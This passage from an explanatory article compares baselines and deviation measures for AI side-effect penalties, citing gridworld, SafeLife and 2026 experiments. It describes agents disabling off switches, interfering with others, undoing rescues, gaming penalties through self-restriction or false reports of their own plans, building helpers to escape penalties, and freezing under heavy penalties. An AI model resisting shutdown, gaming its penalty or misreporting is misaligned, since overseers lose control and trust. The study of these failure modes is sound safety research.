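| Starting state (8 plants) | **8** | 2 | −10 | −16 |

The best action differs between rows, even though the task and the controller's abilities stay the same. Under the inaction baseline, the controller scores highest by letting six plants die, because the penalty counts saving them as a disturbance. Penalizing only losses would fix this example, but it causes problems in other cases.

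Marklund and colleagues point out that researchers on side effects use the baseline as a reference for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not as a value for judging performance. A poor baseline in an evaluation misleads readers of the result, while a poor baseline in a penalty gives the agent a reason to push the world towards that baseline, even if nobody wants it there.

### Three baseline states

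Suppose a robot enters a kitchen at noon, when a pot of hot soup is on the counter. The robot moves a chair and then, as its latest action, opens a window.

The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent begins, such as a kitchen at noon with hot soup, the chair in its original place and the window shut. Some older methods for safe exploration used this baseline, rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state.

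In the inaction baseline, the soup has cooled since noon, but the chair is in its old place and the window is shut.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the kitchen as it would be now if the robot had done nothing instead of its latest action. In this baseline, the soup has cooled and the window is shut, but the chair is in its new place.

With the stepwise baseline, designers also have to allow for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it, the vase is still whole a moment later. Designers therefore compare two forecasts in which the agent does nothing further, one from the current state and one from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first forecast.

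### Measuring the deviation

Physical differences are a poor measure of deviation. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI whose actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If deviation meant the amount of mass displaced, killing everybody would count as trivial by comparison. The two main measures instead compare what the agent could still do from each state.

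The first builds on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, known as the undiscounted version, the distance doesn't matter, only whether the agent can get there.

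The simplest penalty, unreachability, is 1 − R(current state; baseline state). It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything that stops it from getting to the baseline state, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states s:

relative reachability = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

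Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken, so there are eight possible arrangements. Breaking one vase puts four arrangements out of reach for good, and the undiscounted penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking all three leaves only one arrangement, and the penalty is 7/8. The penalty rises with each broken vase, but the first adds more to it than the other two together. This average weights every state equally, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from human feedback.

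Attainable utility, which Alex Turner and two co-authors proposed, uses a set of reward functions instead of a set of states:

attainable utility = average over r of |Vᵣ(baseline) − Vᵣ(current)|

Vᵣ is the most reward of type r that the agent could collect starting from a given state. This formula counts gains as well as losses, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. Designers can use either counting rule with either measure.

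### Sushi, a vase and a box

In a 2019 revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring at random less often over time and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

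Each penalty was tested on each task with eight values of its weight, β, between 0.1 and 300. Only the best result was kept, judged by a hidden score that reflected what the designers wanted. This favoured every penalty, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes, because a penalty failed only when none of the eight weights made it work.

In the sushi task, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square while a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent can take the sushi off the belt on its way without losing any time. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because its reward didn't depend on the sushi and it usually left the dish on the belt.

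Agents with the starting-state baseline and either of the two main measures scored 0, because they took the sushi. Once the diner has eaten it, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, so the penalty counts the meal as a loss and the agent interferes by preventing it. In the other two baselines, the diner also eats the sushi, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. Every penalty with those baselines led to nearly perfect scores.

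Unreachability was an exception. It didn't lead to interference even with the starting-state baseline, because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and gives the agent no reason to touch the sushi. Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

In the vase task, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the inaction baseline, many agents rescued the vase, collected the points and then put it back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step while the vase is intact.

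Suppose the penalty is 2 points a step and the vase in the baseline breaks after four steps. If the agent keeps the rescued vase safe, it is penalized for the remaining 16 steps and ends up with 50 − 32 = 18 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks two steps later, it ends up with 50 − 4 = 46.

Whether agents offset depended on the details of the measure. Every penalty that counted gains led to offsetting, because a whole vase gives the agent more options than a broken one. Discounted relative reachability led to offsetting even when it counted only losses, because breaking a whole vase takes a few steps, which makes the states with a broken one slightly harder to reach. The undiscounted version that counted only losses avoided offsetting, because the agent could still break the vase whenever it liked and so had lost nothing. Discounted attainable utility that counted only losses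 avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to incomplete learning.

Every penalty worked with the starting-state baseline, since the vase was whole at the start. Every penalty also worked with the stepwise baseline. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays whole if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

The box task tested the deviation measures more than the baselines. In this task, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be moved again, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where it can. Even the sideways push is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty, and agents that used it took the short route under all three baselines. Agents that used relative reachability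 or attainable utility got nearly perfect scores under all three.

| Task | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | takes the diner's sushi | leaves it | leaves it |
| Vase | keeps it safe | usually puts it back | keeps it safe |
| Box | keeps it movable | keeps it movable | keeps it movable |

The table covers the two main measures.

### The off switch

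In a fourth task, someone will switch the agent off before it reaches its goal unless it disables the off switch. With the starting-state baseline, no agent disabled the switch, probably because doing so is irreversible. With the inaction baseline, agents left the switch alone if their penalty counted gains, but disabled it if their penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility and counted only losses. An agent that does nothing gets switched off, so staying on gives it more options than it has in the baseline, and a penalty that counts only losses doesn't count this gain.

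Counting gains also discourages an agent from making improvements that people want and, with the inaction baseline, causes offsetting in the vase task. For example, an agent penalized using undiscounted relative reachability disables the switch if the penalty counts only losses, and puts the vase back if it counts gains too. No penalty with either the inaction or the starting-state baseline led the agent to pass all four tests.

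The stepwise baseline passed the first three tests with both main measures. Krakovna and colleagues didn't run the fourth test with it, because their method of forecasting assumed a deterministic world and the task wasn't deterministic.

### Whether the task reward should prevent offsetting

Krakovna came to think that the reward in the vase task was badly designed. In the AXRP interview, she said that in her first version the agent kept taking the vase off the belt and putting it back to collect the reward again. She stopped this by making the vase impossible to catch a second time, which she called a bit of a hack. Rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is whole would remove the reason to put it back. On this view, the task reward should describe what the agent has to achieve, and the penalty should cover everything else.

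Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, doubted that designers could do this for ambitious tasks. The point of a cure for cancer is that people live longer and do things they otherwise couldn't. None of this would happen in a world where the AI did nothing, and nobody could list every such consequence in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that it was hard and said she had no good answer.

Lindner and colleagues give three further reasons for doubt. A reward for the finished state that is large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to accept harmful side effects to reach that state. Some tasks have no finished state because the reward arrives gradually. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

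Offsetting can also be useful. If an AI builds a nuclear power plant that pollutes a river, people want it to clean the river but not to demolish the plant. The inaction baseline rewards it for doing either. The stepwise baseline gives it no reason to do either, which is one of that baseline's main weaknesses. Naiff and Goel think the time since the original action matters. Undoing a recent change may do little harm, but undoing an old one may disrupt plans that people have since based on it.

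### Filtering out what the agent did not cause

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relies on Krakovna's view that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Bad events that happen by default are not side effects of the agent's actions, so the baseline filters them out and gives the agent no reason to prevent them.

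They turn this into a formal test by removing the task reward, so that the agent receives only the part of its reward that concerns side effects. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. Krakovna said in the interview that an agent should do nothing if nobody has asked it to do anything.

Their own method passes this test in deterministic worlds. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other things later in the same place. The agent therefore earns a bonus for still being able to complete possible future tasks. For each task, the bonus is proportional to

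E[γ^max(N, N′)]

N is the number of steps the agent would need from its current state, and N′ is the number a reference agent would need after following the baseline policy. With γ = 0.9, a task that takes each agent five steps is worth 0.59. If the agent breaks a vase that the task requires, N becomes infinite and the value falls to 0. If a diner eats the sushi under the baseline policy, N′ is infinite for every task that involves the sushi. Those tasks are worth 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by taking the sushi.

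In the sushi task, agents interfered once per episode without this filter and never with it. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the filter reduced the average from 0.64 to 0.05. The filter did not change the results in the other tasks, which tested for side effects.

Chance makes the filter harder to apply. Suppose a diner has a 10 percent chance of coming in and eating the sushi. The agent should leave the sushi for a diner who is coming, but it shouldn't destroy sushi that nobody would have eaten. Averaging over both cases doesn't distinguish them. Krakovna suggests comparing runs with the same random events, which is possible in a simulator, but she doesn't know how to do this in the real world.

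### When doing nothing is a harm

People often blame someone for failing to act, and the filtering argument doesn't account for this. A reader commenting on Krakovna's forum post about baselines (posted under the name Vika) asked whether impact measures could distinguish between kinds of inaction, since killing someone by not acting feels different from merely not acting. Krakovna replied that impact measures don't make such judgements. She said that if nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died in the meantime, the agent wouldn't be responsible for the death. She thought the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility.

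Her reply works for an AI that has nothing to do with the death, but it is much weaker for an AI that has taken over a duty. Suppose a hospital replaces the nurses who watch its ventilators with an AI, and a patient dies because the AI ignores an alarm. The patient also dies in the inaction baseline, so the measured impact is zero. But if the hospital had never installed the AI, a nurse would have answered the alarm. As with the idle greenhouse controller that keeps the backup thermostat off, the removal baseline counts a harm that the inaction baseline misses.

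A side-effect penalty can discourage an agent from rescuing someone, as Tong, Lu and colleagues showed in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025). Their gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one gridworld, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the agent's shortest route. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to save time, incidentally rescuing the person in 98.7 percent of episodes. When the researchers added a penalty that compared each action with doing nothing, the rate fell to 0.3 percent, because smashing the vat counted as damage and leaving the person inside carried no penalty. The rate rose to 99.8 percent when they also rewarded the agent for improving the other person's situation.

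Tong and colleagues left the baseline alone and dealt with the omission through a separate reward, in keeping with the filtering argument. Lindner and colleagues argue instead that the baseline should represent a safe policy. For the ventilators, that policy would be to answer every alarm, so ignoring one would count as an impact. This baseline is the better choice when an AI has a few clear duties, but it is less practical for a general-purpose agent, because somebody would have to work out what the agent should do in every situation.

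### Beyond small gridworlds

The exact version of relative reachability compares every state with every other, so it is only practical in tiny worlds. The method based on future tasks ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins unless it used a neural network for estimation. With the network, agents caused about one side effect per episode on this puzzle, compared with three without a penalty.

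A larger test uses SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced it, concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility to SafeLife, which has billions of possible states, whereas the earlier gridworlds had dozens. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells. It causes side effects when it disturbs green cells, which its reward ignores.

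Their penalty compares each action with a no-op in the same state, so it uses a stepwise baseline. It needs only one auxiliary reward function, which they obtained by training a neural network to compress the agent's view of the game into a single number. They measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how those cells would have developed naturally. The table compares agents with the penalty to agents that used the same learning algorithm without it.

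| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create cells, with fewer green cells around | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, with more green cells around | 63% | lower |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues also tested a starting-state penalty, which charged the agent for every cell that differed from its original value. In the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, this penalty prevented side effects well, and in two of them it did better than the attainable utility penalty. But the agents earned less reward. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agents wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. This fits the gridworld finding that the starting state is a poor baseline in a changing world. However, the test doesn't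 isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two penalties also measured deviation differently.

The weight of the penalty mattered too. When Turner and colleagues raised it far enough, the agent stopped moving. Lindner and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem in chaotic surroundings, where even an ordinary action such as walking across a room eventually changes the weather. A penalty that counts all such changes either stops the agent from acting or has so little weight that it fails to prevent real damage. The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable, because it can foresee more of the changes it will cause.

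Recent papers keep the form of the penalty but change what it measures. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weight times the rate of harm relative to a reference action. The designer can choose the reference action directly or take it from a baseline policy. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary rewards of attainable utility with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, and compare each proposed action with a cautious default such as doing nothing. In tests on software repair and text-based games, their method kept the rate of undesirable actions close to a chosen target.

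These tests went well beyond gridworlds, but they measured specific kinds of bad behaviour, such as ethical violations in the games, rather than unwanted changes in general. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished agents, for example with simulated tools, and much less by changing how agents are trained.

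## Comparing each single action with inaction

The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, did well in the sushi, vase and box tasks. In July 2020, Krakovna wrote that researchers considered it the best choice available.

The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because it penalizes the agent for each change only once, on the same step that the agent receives any reward for it. Tong and colleagues chose it partly for this reason and partly because it never penalizes an agent that does nothing.

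It is also convenient to calculate because it depends only on the previous state. The inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed since the agent started, which many learning algorithms don't track.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) tested several versions of attainable utility on five gridworld tasks. The version with a stepwise baseline passed all five, while the version with an inaction baseline failed only the test for offsetting.

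### Inaction rollouts

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tower and then does nothing while it falls. At every step of the fall, the vase is also falling in the baseline, because doing nothing on the latest step wouldn't have stopped it. When the vase hits the ground, it breaks in the baseline too, so the penalty is zero.

The two worlds differ only in the moment after the agent lets go, when one vase is in the air and the other is still in the agent's hands. If the agent can't catch a falling vase, a measure of what it could still do would detect the loss at that moment. But the same measure would miss the loss if the agent put the vase on a slow conveyor belt, because the agent could still take it off again. The agent then waits until the vase falls off the end of the belt and breaks.

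Inaction rollouts are the pair of forecasts in which the agent does nothing further. They are meant to detect such delayed effects. Suppose the agent has just put a vase on a belt that will drop it in two steps.

| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast from the current state | whole | whole | broken | broken |
| Forecast from the baseline state | whole | whole | whole | whole |

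Turner and his co-authors compare the forecasts at a single later step. This is simple, but it misses anything that happens after that step. Here, a comparison one step ahead would find both vases whole. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later steps:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Vₖ is the value of the state that the forecast reaches after k steps, by whatever measure the designer has chosen. Suppose this value is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and γ is 0.9. The baseline forecast has a rollout value of 1. The forecast in which the agent puts the vase on the belt has a rollout value of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, so the penalty for that action is 0.81. Later steps have less weight, so if the belt took 20 steps to drop the vase, the penalty would be only 0.12.

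Rollouts made a difference in the off-switch test because the shutdown that an agent avoids by disabling the switch is a delayed effect. A version of attainable utility without rollouts did not account for this effect, and agents using it disabled the switch unless the penalty's weight was above 1. The length of the rollouts hardly mattered, as long as they included the relevant events.

A rollout requires only a model of what happens after a no-op, which is easier to build than a complete model of the environment. But on a winding road every turn of the wheel seems to prevent a crash, so the agent incurs a penalty each time it steers. In a reply to the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna called this a general problem with rollouts that needs fixing.

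### The open door and the red light

With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion, even if it later prevents the harm. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

In the rollout, the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the vase breaks. The agent is therefore penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it later closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent can walk away without further penalty.

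Suppose a broken vase costs 10 points, and closing the door costs 1 point because it takes time.

| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaction from the start | −10 | −1 |
| Stepwise, counting only losses | −10 | −11 |
| Stepwise, counting gains as well | −10 | −21 |

With either stepwise penalty, the agent does better by leaving the door open. If the penalty counts gains, closing the door brings an even larger penalty, because saving the vase from the wind counts as a second change. The inaction baseline compares the result with a house where nobody opened the door, so the agent closes the door.

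The stepwise baseline can also deter the agent from a harmless trip. If going to the store is worth 5 points, the agent stays at home to avoid the 10-point penalty, although it could have gone out and closed the door for a loss of 1 point.

Krakovna's forum post adds a more serious example. An agent has to drive a car along a straight road from A to B. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent does something. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. In the rollout, the car hits the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision later happens. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking would probably count as a further change.

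Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on low-impact AI, took this as a sign that impact measures need more information about what things mean to people, such as that killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should handle that difference, since hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon, and that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, large or small. Her reply seems right about this example, because even a perfect measure of how bad the collision is would penalize the agent when the car accelerates, not when the agent fails to brake.

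### Desirable and undesirable offsetting

Closing the door, braking, and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are all offsetting, because each undoes an earlier action. People want the agent to close the door and brake, but not to put the vase back. According to Krakovna, the difference is that the vase's survival is the purpose of the task, whereas an open door is only a means of getting to the store.

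Lindner and colleagues propose a general rule that offsetting is desirable when it reverses something the agent did in order to complete the task, and undesirable when it reverses a consequence of completing it. Neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise baseline distinguishes these two cases, so they conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

Lindner and colleagues also sketch how such a baseline might work. Given a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, designers could find everything that depends on the agent's reaching its goal. The baseline would protect those consequences and let the agent undo the rest. In the vase task, the goal is to get the vase off the belt, and the vase survives as a result. The door is already open before the agent reaches the store, and this doesn't depend on its getting there, so the agent would be free to close it. This approach requires a reliable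 causal graph, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a single goal state.

### Rewarding the task only while it stays done

Krakovna prefers to go back to the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every step on which the task is done, which removes its incentive to put the vase back. The agent would still close the door to avoid a penalty. The 2020 paper also recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode.

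The reward has to be larger than the penalty for the change that the task requires, which was 2 points a step for 16 steps in the earlier example. Suppose the designers set the reward at 5 points a step to leave a margin. Keeping the vase whole then earns 80 points, or 48 after the penalty, so the agent would accept any other side effects whose penalties total less than 48 points. It would also lose 5 points for every step it missed because it was switched off. The example illustrates Lindner and colleagues' worries about harmful side effects and resistance to shutdown.

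Their remaining objection is that some tasks have no finished state. For example, an agent might earn a point for each parcel it delivers, and it would make little sense to keep rewarding it for every step that an old parcel stays at its destination.

The inaction baseline is also less convenient because it requires looking back more than one step. Krakovna suggests comparing the agent's state with one drawn at random from the forecast of inaction, so that the number of steps no longer matters. Designers could also calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing a forecast of the agent's whole policy with a forecast of inaction. A reader doubted that this would make training simpler. Krakovna agreed that the single penalty requires a complete model of the environment, but said designers without one could still use the random draw.

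### Restarting or replacing the baseline

If designers can't change the task reward, they could restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. In the vase task, the agent earns its points by taking the vase off the belt. The baseline then restarts from a world where the vase is safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. In the door example, the agent earns its reward only when it reaches the store. Until then, the baseline is a world where the agent never left the house, so the agent closes the door.

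The new baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since it last earned a reward. A summary of the post described the baseline as the last state in which the agent earned a reward. Krakovna corrected this, because a fixed state would bring back the problems of the starting-state baseline.

This method works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn, and each of these would restart the baseline. If the agent earned a reward at every step, the method would reduce to the stepwise baseline. The method still needs rollouts whenever the baseline restarts. Otherwise an agent could reach the store before the wind reached the vase, and the coming damage would become part of the new baseline.

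Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window of several steps, and the baseline is inaction over the same window. A one-step window gives the stepwise baseline, and a window as long as the episode gives the inaction baseline. An agent that opens and closes a door within one window receives no penalty for the vase. It may still undo useful work within the window, but Naiff and Goel think this may be acceptable because undoing a recent change usually does little harm. The penalty also still misses harm that appears after the window ends.

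Another approach is to keep the stepwise baseline but replace the no-op with a better default. If the default driver brakes at red lights, the forecast after accelerating has the car stopping, and the agent isn't penalized for a collision. If the agent then drives through the light, it is compared with a car that stopped, and it receives the full penalty. This fixes the example, but only because someone has already built a driver that stops at red lights. For the open door, the default would have to include closing doors, and a designer who could list all such habits would have little need for a general penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) assume that a baseline policy is available and leave the choice of policy to future work.

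One reader asked why the agent couldn't compare each possible next state with the present one, since killing a pedestrian is a bigger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but said it gives an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now, so letting someone switch it off would count as an enormous change.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) starts from the purpose of the penalty. It shows that an agent that will learn its true objective only after a delay should stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives until then. This gives designers a score for comparing penalties. But the choice of plausible objectives then helps determine which effects are penalized, as a baseline would. If too many of the objectives involve having sushi and too few involve letting people eat it, the agent has a reason to take the diner's meal.

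### Chaotic surroundings

All these methods have trouble in chaotic environments, where ordinary actions have large and unpredictable effects. Naiff and Goel point out that even lifting a finger could eventually change who is born.

Suppose an agent can earn 5 points by crossing a room. Crossing it changes the weather, which adds 10 to the measured deviation. Breaking a vase on the way adds 1 more, and walking around the vase takes time worth 1 point. The agent prefers walking around the vase to breaking it only if the penalty's weight, β, is above 1. But it prefers walking around the vase to standing still only if 5 − 1 − 10β is positive, which requires β to be below 0.4. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent never crosses the room without breaking the vase. It breaks the vase if β is below about 0.45 and stands still if β is higher.

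Lindner and colleagues argue that this matters most for typical actions, such as moving around, which an agent needs for nearly every task. If only an unusual action such as firing a weapon had chaotic effects, a penalty that prevented it would interfere little with ordinary work.

One response is to describe the world less precisely, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with their list of readings. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because even a coarse description includes tomorrow's weather, and an advanced AI might develop a more detailed description of its own. Making the agent worse at prediction would also make it worse at foreseeing real damage.

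They think the deviation measure has to distinguish a slightly different breeze from a hurricane, which requires putting a value on different changes. Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the toxic process. Changing the baseline wouldn't help either, because an idle plant is a reasonable comparison and the problem is measuring waste in kilograms.

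Agents learn to do nothing when nothing outweighs a penalty. *RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment with a different kind of penalty, for specific violations that a program can check. When the agents received only this penalty and no reward for the outcome, their success rate fell to zero in every run.

### Paying to have fewer options

Armstrong also objected that an impact penalty can lead an agent to accept a loss in order to limit its own future choices. In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Its penalty uses attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward, for reaching a red button. Pressing the red button is not part of the robot's goal, but every step toward or away from it changes how easily the robot could press it, and so incurs a penalty.

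Suppose being n steps from the red button is worth 0.9ⁿ. The robot starts seven steps away, and its route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one before ending seven steps away again. The approach raises the value from 0.48 to 0.73, and the rest of the walk lowers it back to 0.48, so the penalties add up to 0.50. If the blue button is worth 0.4, the trip isn't worthwhile.

Now suppose the robot can first give up moving south for 14 turns, and that the last step to the red button is a southward one. The earliest it could then press the button is turn 15, when pressing it has a value of 0.21, so the restriction incurs a penalty of 0.48 − 0.21 = 0.27. After that, walking adds no penalty because the robot's position no longer affects when it could press the red button. It could always get back to the square above that button before the 14 turns are over. The robot therefore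 reaches the blue button with a net gain of 0.13.

Armstrong calls this time-inconsistency because the agent would accept a loss now to restrict what it can do later. The case is odd because the robot gives up moves it would never have made. The restriction changes only the hypothetical robot in the calculation, which heads for the red button. The real robot takes the same route but receives about half the penalty, so the penalty no longer measures what the robot does to its surroundings.

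Armstrong's later post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the use of attainable utility. Attainable utility measures how well the agent could do if it chose the best available actions, so the penalty depends on which actions are available. The same problem therefore arises with the inaction and starting-state baselines, although the stepwise baseline at first seemed to be the cause because it starts afresh at every step. If a penalty depended only on the states of the world, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would have no reason to restrict itself.

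Armstrong adds that this distinction depends partly on how the situation is described. A designer can treat the loss of southward moves as a change in the world, so that a robot that tries to go south stays where it is. The agent is then technically consistent, but it still restricts itself in this way to reduce its penalties.

One reader questioned whether an agent can restrict itself without penalty. If a robot can break its own legs, the model of its environment should include that action. Leaving it out is a mistake in the model, separate from any mistake in the reward. The reader also pointed out that the trick depends on what calculates the penalty. An outside program could keep calculating it as if the robot could still move south. But if that program relied on the robot's own reports of what it would do, the robot could report that it would never take an action with a high penalty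 and receive almost no penalty from then on.

Another reply was that self-restriction may sometimes be welcome, for example if an agent gains power in only one narrow area. This is a fair point about real restrictions, but the robot becomes no safer by giving up moves it had no use for. Armstrong's diagnosis means that designers would have to change how they measure deviation, because changing the baseline won't solve the problem.

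The stepwise baseline has its own weakness when an agent can build helpers. After building one, the agent can do nothing itself and incur little or no further penalty while the helper does the work.

### The dispute in 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the stepwise baseline, and which baseline they use depends largely on what they need it for. Marklund and colleagues, who want to judge whether an AI has done harm overall, compare everything that happened with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Under this comparison, an AI that left the door open would not be excused just because the broken vase had become the default.

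Methods that guide an agent from one decision to the next, such as those in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* and in the work of Overman and Bayati, still mostly compare single actions with a reference action. Overman and Bayati also adjust the weight of the penalty as the agent works:

new weight = old weight + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of bad outcomes that the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05 and η is 1, the weight rises by 0.95 after each bad outcome and falls by 0.05 after each good one, so it stays level on average when one outcome in 20 is bad. The designers don't have to guess the right weight in advance, as long as someone can recognise a bad outcome soon after it happens.

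Their guarantee also requires that a high enough weight stops the harm. At such a weight, the agent always chooses the default action. That is reasonable for a coding agent that can leave a decision to a person, but in Krakovna's car example, doing nothing at the red light kills the pedestrian.
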